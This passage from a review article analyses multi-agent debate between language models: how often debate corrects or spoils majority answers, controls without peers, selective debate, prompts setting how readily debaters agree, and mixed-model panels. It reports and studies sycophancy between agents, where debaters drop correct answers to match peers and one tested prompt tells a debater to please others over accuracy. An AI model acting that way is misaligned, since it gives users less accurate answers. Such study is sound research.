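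How often copies change their answers doesn't reliably predict how many right answers they lose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet 2.2%. Before the debates, the researchers challenged each model with counterarguments of varying strength, sometimes adding that other agents agreed with the counterargument. Model families that gave in more often in this test tended to lose more correct majorities in debate, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Families whose initial votes were more accurate tended to lose fewer, and this correlation was almost as strong (−0.82).

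### Keeping every initial majority

One way to avoid collapse is to run the debate but always keep the initial majority answer. Li and colleagues calculated the effect of this rule on the 6,525 debates between copies of open models. It would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 questions, or 8.5 points of accuracy, which a count of collapses alone would miss.

The balance varies a great deal by model:

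| Model | Debates | Collapses | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 |

The two Qwen models account for 532 of the 804 corrections. Qwen3-8B's majority answer was right on 28% of questions before debate and about 62% afterward. The 34-point rise suggests something was wrong with the initial answers, especially since the same model got about 60% of its first answers right on another set of MMLU-Pro questions in the same paper. For Llama and Phi together, debate produced 272 corrections and 198 collapses, a gain of about 1.8 points. This is probably a better estimate of how much debate helps a model whose first answers are sound.

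Missing answers may also explain DeepSeek V4 Flash's large gain on GPQA, from 56.1% before debate to 74.7% after. In 40 of its 198 debates, the panel had no readable initial majority, and these panels were counted as wrong at the start.

All these gains are measured against a vote over three answers, but a debate with three copies and three rounds produces twelve. Li and colleagues don't report a vote over twelve independent answers, so their table can't show whether the discussion helped more than nine additional samples would have. Du's comparison on GSM8K also left out the larger votes, and debate's advantage disappeared when Huang's group ran them. The 804 corrections are good evidence for keeping the result of a debate that has already taken place, but much weaker evidence for holding one.

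### Peers against private revision

The main set of debates doesn't show how many of the corrections needed peers either. Li and colleagues tested this in a follow-up in which the debate and the control started from the same initial answers. In the control, which they call private revision, each copy got the debate prompt with only its own previous response. The follow-up included eleven combinations of a reasoning model and a test. Five of them are shown here:

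| Model and test | Collapses | Corrections | Accuracy before and after debate (%) | Extra right answers with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 9 of 754 | 7 of 212 | 75.4 → 76.3 | 13 of 1,000 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MMLU-Pro | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 | 47.2 → 47.2 | 44 of 1,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b (low effort), MMLU-Pro | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 | 69.2 → 73.3 | 26 of 2,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b (medium effort), MMLU-Pro | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 | 74.6 → 77.0 | 22 of 2,000 |
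| gpt-oss-20b (low effort), hard MATH | 7 of 1,155 | 20 of 61 | 87.2 → 92.6 | 50 of 1,324 |

R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. Hard MATH is the most difficult level of a set of competition problems.

Every reasoning model had both collapses and corrections. With more reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b started out more accurate and had fewer of both. In all eleven combinations, the panel that read its peers' answers ended with more right answers than the panel that revised privately, by 0.1 to 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in seven of them.

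Much of this advantage may come from breaking ties. The follow-up counts a panel as wrong if it ends in a tie, which with three copies usually means three different answers. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH problems, debate gained 71 right answers, but corrections exceeded collapses by only 13. The other 58 came from the 108 panels that started without a majority. In the four MMLU-Pro runs with Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, collapses outnumbered corrections 66 to 57, yet accuracy rose slightly in each run because some tied panels settled on the right answer.

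The researchers measured the effect of ties in twelve further settings with models that weren't in reasoning mode. Peer debate scored 1.4 to 4.8 points higher than private revision when ties counted as wrong. When a tied panel instead got the average credit for choosing one of its answers at random, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favor of peer debate to 0.4 points against it, with a small advantage for peer debate in most settings. It would be misleading to attribute the full 4.8 points to persuasion, since a few more independent answers would also break many of the ties.

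Li and colleagues say their results don't show that debate beats a single model given the same amount of computation. They didn't test longer reasoning by one copy of the model. The private-revision panels made as many calls as the debates but couldn't use them to generate fresh answers.

### Why the studies point in different directions

The two papers' results look less contradictory when measured against the same baseline. Li and colleagues measure their large gains from the initial vote to the end of the debate. By that measure, Qwen also gains a lot in Bertalanič and Fortuna's GSM-Hard test, where the panel went from at most 39.7% to 58.8%. But copies that revised alone reached 61.0%, so the gain didn't depend on the peers. Some of the 804 corrections could likewise have come from a second attempt, but that part of the study has no control without peers.

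The studies disagree about whether peers beat self-revision, probably in part because their controls differ. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, a self-revising copy saw only its previous answer, so it had a reason to work the problem again. In private revision, a copy saw its whole previous response and was prompted to defend its position unless it found a genuine error in its reasoning, which would likely lead to fewer useful changes. Li and colleagues checked two models with a neutral request for self-review, and peers still led by about 2.5 points, though again with ties counted as wrong.

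Panel size affects how often the copies tie. On a hard question with up to ten options, three copies often give three different answers, and discussion can then produce a majority. Ten copies usually have a most common answer before any discussion, and Bertalanič and Fortuna settled any ties by the copies' stated confidence. Each of their copies also had nine other solutions to read instead of two, and each solution was cut short.

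The choice of models also matters, since Ministral produced the result least favorable to debate and the other study didn't test it. But size alone can't explain the disagreement, because both papers include models of around 8 billion parameters and both found small differences between peers and self-revision in reasoning models. The tests differ too. GSM-Hard mostly tests arithmetic with awkward numbers, and a peer's solution is little help to a copy that can't check the arithmetic.

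### Debating only when it is likely to help

If debate repairs some answers and spoils others, it would be better to debate only the questions where it will help, which would also save tokens. The simplest test is whether the copies already agree. Hao's group used this test to choose which questions got a second round. Disagreement is a good warning sign of collapse, but Li and colleagues found that it also comes before corrections.

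The researchers tried several rules for overriding debates that seemed to be going wrong. One returned the initial majority answer whenever the majority changed in the first round. In one set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, but all of the collapses came from the four Qwen models with truncated replies. After the reruns, it prevented 16 collapses and lost 17 corrections. Another rule estimated the risk of collapse from how easily the copies had given way to counterarguments before the debate. When the researchers tuned this rule on three models to maximize accuracy and applied it to a fourth, it never overrode a debate, because no setting that overrode any debates had improved accuracy on the first three.

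*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026; first posted in November 2025) decides whether to debate a question before any debate starts. One copy of the model answers the question, must then argue for a different answer, and states its confidence in each. A program extracts 41 features from this text, such as its length, readability and number of hedging words. A small neural network uses these features and the stated confidence to make the decision. The researchers trained the network on two question sets that they didn't use for testing. The aim is to find wrong answers that show signs of hesitation, since a debate is less likely to correct a confident mistake.

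Their tests with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, show how much there is to gain from choosing well. On GSM8K, debating every question corrected 19.1% of answers and spoiled 14.0%. The selective method debated about 22% of the questions, which kept corrections worth 16.2 points and let in only 2.7 points of losses. The table compares accuracy and average tokens per question:

| Method | MedQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
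|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 76.6% (653) | 71.3% (618) | 86.8% (764) |
| Vote over five answers | 77.3% (3,482) | 74.5% (3,622) | 88.2% (3,772) |
| Debate on every question | 81.9% (4,034) | 76.4% (3,446) | 89.5% (3,348) |
| Selective debate | 82.0% (1,300) | 84.8% (1,025) | 89.2% (1,010) |

Selective debate matched full debate on MedQA and MMLU using about a third of the tokens, and beat it by 8 points on GSM8K. It also outperformed DOWN, an earlier method that holds a debate when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Fan and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide because it was often high for wrong answers.

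The GSM8K result needs some caution because the single-answer score of 71.3% is lower than the 76.7% that Huang's group measured for ChatGPT in 2023, and surprisingly poor for a model released more than a year later. The 512-token limit on replies may have cut some solutions short. If so, the network could be gaining accuracy by spotting unfinished answers, a problem that a longer limit would fix with less compute than a debate.

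The voting baseline may also be too weak, because the default temperature was 0, at which five answers from one model are nearly identical and voting adds little. The method triggers Liang's adversarial form of debate. The token savings should carry over to cooperating copies, since skipping any debate saves tokens, but the accuracy gains may not. A network that finds questions where an assigned opponent helps won't necessarily find those where cooperating copies would help.

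## Telling the copies how much to agree

Researchers have tried telling the copies in the prompt how readily to agree during a debate. In 2023, Du's group noticed that prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to better final answers. Other debate protocols did better when the copies gave in more easily.

### An opponent who has to disagree

Liang, He and colleagues (2023) found that a model asked to reconsider its answer tended to keep it, even if it was wrong. To fix this, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* introduces the opponent and judge that later benchmarks tested. The opponent has to disagree with the first copy's answer and give its own. After each exchange, the judge either settles on an answer or lets the debate continue, for up to three rounds.

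In one of their examples, a circle rolls once around another with three times its radius, and the model has to work out how many turns the small circle makes. The model answered 3, the ratio of the circumferences, both when reasoning step by step and after reflecting on its answer. In the debate, the opponent objected that the small circle makes an extra turn by traveling around the large one. The judge accepted this and gave the right answer, 4.

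On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% with a direct answer, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. Debate's lead over self-consistency is 15 questions, or about 1.6 standard errors. Self-consistency may also have been a weak baseline, because the researchers report running their experiments at temperature 0, where repeated samples vary little.

Liang's group then varied the instruction on a translation task, using Chinese sentences whose literal English translation is wrong. One of the four prompts required the debaters to agree on every point, and another required them to disagree on every point. The default prompt told them that they needn't fully agree, since the aim was to find the correct answer. Some disagreement was necessary for good translations, but the prompt requiring disagreement on every point, under which the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time,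 didn't produce the best ones.

The researchers speculate that constant disagreement polarizes the debaters, so that they try to win instead of looking for the truth. They didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that a debater that has to reject every point also has to reject the correct ones. When GPT-3.5 played all three roles, the judge preferred the opponent's answer 104 times and the first debater's 87 times, with 9 ties. In many of those 87 cases, the opponent was probably arguing against the better translation.

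### Agreeing 90% of the time

Smit and colleagues tested a simpler instruction in their comparison of debate methods, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time". A copy sees only one question per call, so it can't count how often it has agreed, and the percentage works as a hint about how easily to give in. When they gave the instruction to the opponent in Liang's method, higher percentages did produce more agreement in the first round.

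On 376 questions from the US medical licensing exam, changing the agreement percentage improved Liang's method by about 15% and Du's by about 5%, but had little effect on ChatEval. Telling the opponent to agree 90% of the time moved Liang's method from worst to best on MedQA, ahead of self-consistency and Medprompt. However, the 376 questions are part of MedQA, so the researchers chose the 90% setting on nearly a third of the questions they used to test it. The setting also worked with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral.

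On the trick questions from Liang's group, the pattern reversed, and more disagreement gave better answers. This evidence is weaker, because Smit's group used only 50 of the questions and offered two answers for each, so a copy could score 50% by guessing. But the reversal makes sense, since the questions are designed so that the obvious answer is wrong.

A little arithmetic shows why the best setting depends on the questions. Suppose the first debater is right with probability a. The opponent always disagrees, and when the first debater is wrong, it finds the right answer with probability f. When one of the two is right, the judge picks that side with probability j. The debate is then right with probability

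j × (a + (1 − a) × f)

With f = 0.5 and j = 0.75, if the first debater is right 26% of the time, as GPT-3.5 was on the trick questions, the debate is right 47% of the time. If the first debater is right 60% of the time, so is the debate, and at 80% the debate does worse, at less than 68%. An opponent that is free to agree avoids most of this loss, because a judge that hears the same right answer from both sides can't easily choose a wrong one.

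Whether a prompt should encourage agreement also depends on how readily the debaters already agree. Du's copies agree readily without being told to, so a prompt that makes them more stubborn can keep them from dropping right answers. The opponent in Liang's protocol contradicts even right answers, so letting it agree helps. Both changes move the debaters away from an extreme, which may be why both improved accuracy.

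### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied these instructions more systematically in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using debates with and without a judge. They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate. A debater is sycophantic if it gives up a right answer to match another agent's wrong one, and a judge is sycophantic if it repeats a polished or confident answer without evaluating it.

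One of their three measures is the disagreement collapse rate. Among debates that begin with the agents disagreeing and at least one of them right, it is the share that end with at least one agent wrong. This is much broader than a majority going from right to wrong. If the same two of three copies are right at the start and the end, the debate counts as a collapse, although a majority vote would have given the right answer both times.

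The negative agreement rate is supposed to measure how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement. But the printed formula counts rounds after which no agent has the right answer, so it isn't clear exactly what the published values measure. For the third measure, the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini reads the debate and rates from 0 to 100 how much an agent repeats others without reasoning independently.

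Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, and Llama 3.3 70B. The debates ran for five rounds on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and on the validation set of CommonsenseQA. The debaters followed Du's protocol. In half the experiments, a Qwen judge read the debate and chose one of the debaters' answers. The table gives the percentage right for panels of identical copies, before the researchers added any instructions about agreement:

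| Panel | MMLU-Pro: one copy | Debate | Debate with judge | CommonsenseQA: one copy | Debate | Debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 65.6 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 85.3 |
| Three Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |

According to the paper's abstract, sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single agent, but the scores are more mixed. Including panels that combined the two models, debate without a judge beat the better of its models answering alone in 7 of 14 comparisons, and debate with a judge did so in all 14. Most of the gains on CommonsenseQA are about a point or less. The judge's contribution to the Llama panels is also hard to separate from the choice of judge, because the judge was Qwen, the stronger model on MMLU-Pro. With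 Qwen as judge, the Llama panels reached 65.6% and 66.3%, just under Qwen's score alone.

The comparison with one agent also leaves out a majority vote, so the gain from 66.5% to 72.1% can't be credited to the discussion.

### Mixing the instructions

Yao and colleagues wrote eight system prompts to control sycophancy. At level 1, the "troublemaker" end of the scale, a debater must put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. At level 8, the "peacemaker" end, the prompt reads "Your primary goal is to please other agents", and the debater may sacrifice factual accuracy to do so.

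The name "troublemaker" is a bit misleading. The level 1 prompt doesn't require the debater to disagree, so a troublemaker has little in common with the opponent in Liang's protocol. The prompts also change how much weight the debater gives to accuracy, not just to agreement, so it's not surprising that debates between peacemakers went badly.

With two debaters, the researchers tried every combination of agreement levels, including no instruction. On CommonsenseQA, two copies of Qwen scored between 82.0%, when both were peacemakers, and 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without instruction. A Qwen debating a Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without instruction, so the instructions mattered more when the two models differed. The Qwen and Llama pair also had the widest gap between the best and worst combinations, 5.9 points on MMLU-Pro.

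From these results, Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers and troublemakers, arguing that a panel needs some disagreement but also agents willing to accept a better answer. The evidence for this is thin. On CommonsenseQA, the Qwen and Llama pair did best when both were troublemakers. In a three-agent panel of one Llama and two Qwens, the best combination did pair a peacemaker with troublemakers, but it was the highest of very many scores on the same questions. Each score on CommonsenseQA has a standard error of about a point, and the best of 81 combinations beat the pair without instructions by only 1.1 points. A gain of that size could easily come from picking the highest of so many scores.

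No combination brought either of these pairs up to the 85.5% that a single Qwen copy scored on CommonsenseQA. The pairs' best scores were 83.9% and 82.1%. The evidence that very agreeable debaters do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular mix helps.

Changing the judge's instructions made little difference. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy stayed around 86–87% whether the judge was told to insist on correct answers or to please the debaters. The judge has few chances to be sycophantic in this set-up because it must choose one of the debaters' answers, so it has no real choice when they agree and can't please both when they disagree.

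The study's evidence that sycophancy causes debates to fail is correlational. Across the CommonsenseQA experiments, debaters with higher sycophancy scores had higher negative agreement rates, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between the sycophancy score and the disagreement collapse rate was 0.64. Part of the debaters' correlation comes from overlap between the two measures. GPT-5-mini's instructions count changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning as sycophantic, and a copy that drops a right answer in a two-agent debate will usually have moved to its peer's wrong one. The study also has no self-revision control, so the copies might have abandoned some of their answers even without peers.

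Yao and colleagues also found that sycophancy scores were usually lowest in the first round and rose afterward, and they recommend stopping after two or three rounds. This agrees with Choi's results, in which longer debates tended to score lower.

### Friendly and hostile debates about opinions

All these experiments measured whether the final answer was right, so it is hard to tell how the instructions affected the debaters. Qian looked at the debaters directly, using 50 questions from international surveys on political and social issues. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, all of which reasoned before replying. Each model first answered alone, then debated in committees of two or three for four or five turns.

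Before every turn, the program assigned one of three tones. A friendly turn came with an instruction to look for common ground and concede readily when the other side had a point. A hostile turn came with an instruction to stress-test every position and not agree merely to be agreeable. A neutral turn had no instruction about tone. In each reply, the model reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and also gave its current answer to the survey question. This is how often models in two-member committees reported strong agreement, in percent:

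| Committee | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 |
| Different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 |
| Models from different developers | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 |

Across all committees, including those with three members, strong agreement ranged from 70.7% to 96.3% in friendly turns and from 9.5% to 19.3% in hostile ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the replies without knowing the tone or the model's own rating, and its rating matched the model's in 82% to 92% of cases. So the instruction changed the content of the replies as well as the model's ratings.

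The replies became more qualified, but only 9 of 7,797 reported strong disagreement. In hostile turns, copies of Terra mostly moved from strong to partial agreement. They reported partial disagreement in 12.0% of these turns, compared with 43.7% for models from different developers.

Even so, models kept their initial option in more than 90% of comparisons and switched in only 4% to 5% of individual turns. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the claim that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra accepted Inkling's conclusion but attacked two of its reasons, including the idea that university is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points, rewrote its reasons and kept its answer.

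In this example, the two models agreed from the start, so neither had a reason to switch. Qian's main comparison doesn't separate such cases from those in which the models started with different answers, so a high share of unchanged answers is less striking than it sounds.

In a follow-up experiment, Qian privately instructed one member of a mixed pair to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. Strong agreement in the other member's next reply fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but that member changed its option only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. With 300 cases in each condition, the difference is about four switches.

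Models that switched answers had usually conceded first. In the 55 sampled turns where a model received pushback and then reported strong agreement with it, the model nearly always changed its answer if the two models were from the same family, and did so 55% of the time if they were from different developers. Models that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. An explicit concession is therefore a fairly good sign that a model's position has changed, but the general level of agreement in a debate is a poor one.

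Some features of the experiment encourage models to keep their positions. The prompt for each turn tells the model not to change its position "merely because you were asked to report it", and each model can see its own initial answer throughout the debate. For Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of its chosen option rose from 46% when it saw only the question to 93% once its earlier answer was in the discussion. Peers had much less effect. After pushback, Qwen's most likely rating of its own earlier position text dropped from complete agreement to mostly agreeing in 46 of 55 cases, but its chosen option stayed the same.

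Qian's results show that panel members can express disagreement without changing their positions. They don't show whether more disagreement would make a panel more accurate, because the survey questions have no right answers. The results may also not carry over to factual questions. A peer can point out an arithmetic error that a model will recognize, but a well-argued opinion on trade policy gives the model less reason to abandon its own. Qian suggests that members rarely change one another's positions because they share a prompt and have similar knowledge, and that giving them different information would have more effect than changing their tone. That is plausible, but the paper leaves testing it to later work.

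### Where the agreeableness comes from

A common explanation for agreeable debaters is that models learn to agree from training on human ratings and keep doing so in debates with other models. Du's group suggested this in 2023, and Yao and colleagues attribute models' intrinsic sycophancy to biases learned in training.

The evidence for this is indirect. Sharma's group, which attributed sycophancy partly to human ratings, studied conversations with users. Qian's and Yao's groups did observe agreement between models, but they changed prompts and compared finished models without varying the training, so their results don't show what produced the agreement. Yao's group found Llama more sycophantic than Qwen, for example, but the two models differ in size and training data as well as in how their developers used human ratings.

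Copies of one model probably agree with each other partly because they tend to hold the same views. In Qian's neutral turns, two copies of Terra reported strong agreement 87.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for pairs from different developers. A trained habit of agreeing with whoever is speaking would not easily explain that gap on its own. Liang's group and Qian also both found that models persist in defending their own earlier answers, which doesn't fit a general tendency to give way.

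A direct test would run the same debates with a model before and after its training on human ratings, with a self-revision control to measure how often it changes its answers without a debate. Another test would train copies of one model under different rewards, such as a reward for winning arguments, and compare how often each gives up a right answer. Without such tests, the training explanation is a reasonable guess about debates between copies, based mostly on evidence about conversations with people.

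## Panels of different models

Most of the debates described so far were between copies of one model. A common response to their poor results is that copies give one another little new information, and that debate needs a panel of different models, which have learned different things and so make different mistakes.

Mixing models can raise a panel's score by improving its initial answers or by making the discussion more useful. Separating these effects requires comparing a vote taken before the discussion with one taken after it, as with panels made of copies of one model.

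### Why different mistakes help

Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. They might miss the same 30 questions, overlap only as much as chance would predict, or never miss the same question. The last two columns show how many questions the pair gets right if, whenever only one model is right, a discussion settles on the right answer 75% or 40% of the time:

| Overlap in mistakes | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Score at 75% | Score at 40% |
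|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| As chance predicts | 49 | 42 | 9 | 80.5 | 65.8 |
| None | 40 | 60 | 0 | 85 | 64 |

When the mistakes overlap completely, neither model can correct the other, and the pair improves only if the discussion produces a correct answer that neither had at first. When the mistakes differ, the pair can gain up to 30 points. Tossing a coin to settle each disagreement would score 70 in every row, so to beat that the models have to recognize the right answer in more than half of their disagreements. If they recognize it less than half the time, having different mistakes lowers the score.

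With three models, two can outvote one model's mistake. If each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and no two miss the same one, a majority vote gets all 100 right without any discussion. If their mistakes overlap only by chance, the vote gets about 78 right. Voting alone can therefore provide much of the benefit of combining models that make different mistakes.

### How different the models are

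The mistakes of leading models are less varied than the reply to the critics assumes. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both missed an MMLU question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The researchers also studied 349 models on a harder set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, where the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

They also fitted an equation to find out which pairs agreed most on MMLU. For two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts that they share a wrong answer

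0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 74%

of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. Picking the best model from each of several companies is the obvious way to build a mixed panel, and by this estimate it gives a panel whose members usually make the same mistake when they are wrong together. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim's group knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

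*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This is higher than Kim's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because Kim's covers pairs of models, while this one covers all the models that failed a question.

These rates apply only when models are wrong together and don't measure how often that happens. A panel can still do better on questions that only some of its members get wrong. But when two different models give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like independent confirmation, and they may not catch the error by checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

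### ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 at one table

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) was an early test of a mixed panel, made up of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each model answers a question, explains its answer and states its confidence. In each later round, it reads the panel's answers, grouped by how many models chose each one, along with the explanations and confidence. The discussion ends when all three agree, or after three rounds.

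The final answer comes from a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence. Because the models usually state high confidence, the program spreads the scores out. Full confidence counts as 1, confidence of at least 0.9 but below 1 counts as 0.8, and confidence of 0.6 or less counts as only 0.1.

The prompts also contained examples meant to help each model persuade the others. For each model, the researchers found four questions that it first got wrong but answered correctly after reading a human explanation. They put those explanations in the other two models' prompts.

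On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer, the mixed panel scored 79.0%. Claude 2 alone scored 73.7%, and the best debate between three copies of one model scored 71.3%. On questions about dates, the panel scored 86.7%, Claude 2 scored 78.7%, and the best single-model debate scored 75.3%. The voting baseline was weaker than it should have been because it used only ChatGPT, which scored 11 points below Claude 2 on dates. Even so, a vote over nine ChatGPT answers matched the mixed panel on GSM8K, 85.7% to 85.3%.

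Chen and colleagues also report the StrategyQA scores round by round, which separates the gain from mixing from the gain from talking:

| Stage | ChatGPT | Bard | Claude 2 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| After one round | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.3 | 77.0 |
| After two rounds | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 79.0 |
| After three rounds | 77.0 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 78.7 |

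Before the discussion, the vote was less than a point above Claude 2 alone, so mixing models without discussion added almost nothing. Two rounds of discussion added 4.7 points. This matches the prediction in the reply to the critics and is the opposite of what Choi's group found with copies of one model.

The evidence is thin, though, since 4.7 points on 100 questions is about five questions. The panel kept its lead over Claude 2 on the full StrategyQA test set (78.4% against 72.7%), but that result doesn't include a vote before the discussion. Much of the improvement also depended on the human explanations. Without them, the panel finished at 74.5%, about the same as the initial vote of the panel that had them. On the date questions, which came without human explanations, the panel still beat Claude 2 by 8 points, but without an initial vote we can't tell how much of that lead came from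 the discussion.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the three models with three copies of ChatGPT and kept everything else the same, the StrategyQA score fell 6.8 points to 72.2%. They credit the difference to diversity. But ChatGPT was the weakest of the three on this test when each answered alone, so the change also made the panel weaker. Three copies of Claude 2 would have been a better control. A panel that included GPT-4 scored 87.7%, against 83.7% for a debate between three copies of GPT-4. This is a fairer comparison of models, although the copies didn't have the human explanations.

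### A different model for each reply

Zhang and colleagues found in their benchmark that debate rarely beat a single step-by-step answer, and they proposed mixing models as the remedy. They kept the debate methods the same, but each time an agent had to write something, the program chose at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. An agent's second answer could thus come from a different model than its first. With three agents, the chance that all the initial answers come from the same model is 2 × (½)³, or one quarter.

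Mixing two models reportedly improved Du's method by 6.4% and Exchange-of-Thought by 8.2%, averaged over the nine test sets. These are relative gains over the average of the two models' scores when each debated only with itself. For Du's method, the score rose from 72.1% to 76.7%, or 4.6 points. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 77.0% with a single step-by-step answer, slightly above the mixed debate, so anyone with both models could use GPT-4o-mini instead.

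As before, part of the trouble was that the debating agents weren't told to reason step by step. The table gives averages over the seven test sets on which a vote is possible, calculated from the published scores:

| Method | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one step-by-step answer | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, majority vote | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini copies debating, step-by-step prompts | 80.5 |
| Mixed debate, original prompts | 80.0 |
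| Mixed debate, step-by-step prompts | 82.1 |

The study's most encouraging result for debate came with the better prompts, when the mixed debate scored about 1.7 points higher than both the vote and the debate between copies. It beat the vote on six of the seven sets, with the largest gains on MMLU (5.1 points) and AGIEval (3.0 points), a collection of questions from exams such as the LSAT.

The gains from mixed debates don't show that discussion helped, because Zhang and colleagues don't report a vote over answers from the same two models without discussion, using, say, three step-by-step answers from each. Such a vote might well have done better than a vote over GPT-4o-mini's answers alone, since Llama was stronger on MMLU and GPT-4o-mini was far ahead on MMLU-Pro. Zhang's group found that the mixed debates gained mainly on questions that only one of the two models could solve when debating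 with itself, and a vote over both models' answers could also gain on those.

### Strong models that outnumber weak ones

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, did take a vote before and after each discussion. They ran Du's protocol for two rounds with every combination of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models are very unequal. On MMLU, one answer was right 82.6% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 55.6% for Llama and 34.0% for Mistral. Each score below averages five runs of 100 questions, and the arrows run from the vote on the initial answers to the vote after the debate:

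| Panel | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
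| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

On CommonSenseQA, debate lowered the accuracy of the vote for all ten panels. Several of these losses could be noise, since most scores have a standard error of about 2 points, but the losses for the weaker panels are large. The panels also share models, so these aren't ten independent results. Of the ten panels, debate raised accuracy for three on MMLU and six on GSM8K.

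Having a majority of stronger models didn't protect a panel from losing accuracy in debate. Discussion lowered the accuracy of two Llamas and a Mistral by 7 to 8 points on all three datasets. Replacing one of three Llamas with a Mistral lowered the accuracy of the initial vote by 5 to 10 points, and discussion then lowered the mixed panel's accuracy by about twice as much as it did for three Llamas. So the weaker model did harm through both its vote and its arguments.

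Debate helped most, by up to 5.6 points, when GPT-4o-mini was grouped with two weaker models, at least one of them a Llama. In those panels, GPT-4o-mini presumably persuaded the others some of the time. The largest gain is hard to interpret because the panel with one of each model scored only 57.8% on MMLU before debate, well below the 65.8% for GPT-4o-mini with two Mistrals, even though Llama is much better than Mistral. The way the program settles three-way ties may explain the low starting score. If so, debate could appear to correct mistakes when it only broke ties.

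Even where debate helped, it rarely made the panel worth using. After debating, no mixed panel beat a single answer from GPT-4o-mini by more than 1.4 points on any set, and most scored far below it. These results closely resemble Choi's theorem for mixed panels, in which discussion pulls the better agent down and the weaker one up. They are weaker evidence about models that are equally good but make different mistakes, where mixing should help. The three models in Chen and colleagues' panel were much closer in ability on StrategyQA, which may be one reason their discussion went better.

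Wynn and colleagues also found that agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and that an agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. They did not test agents revising alone, but Hao's experiment with GPT-4o showed that a large share of such changes can happen without peers.

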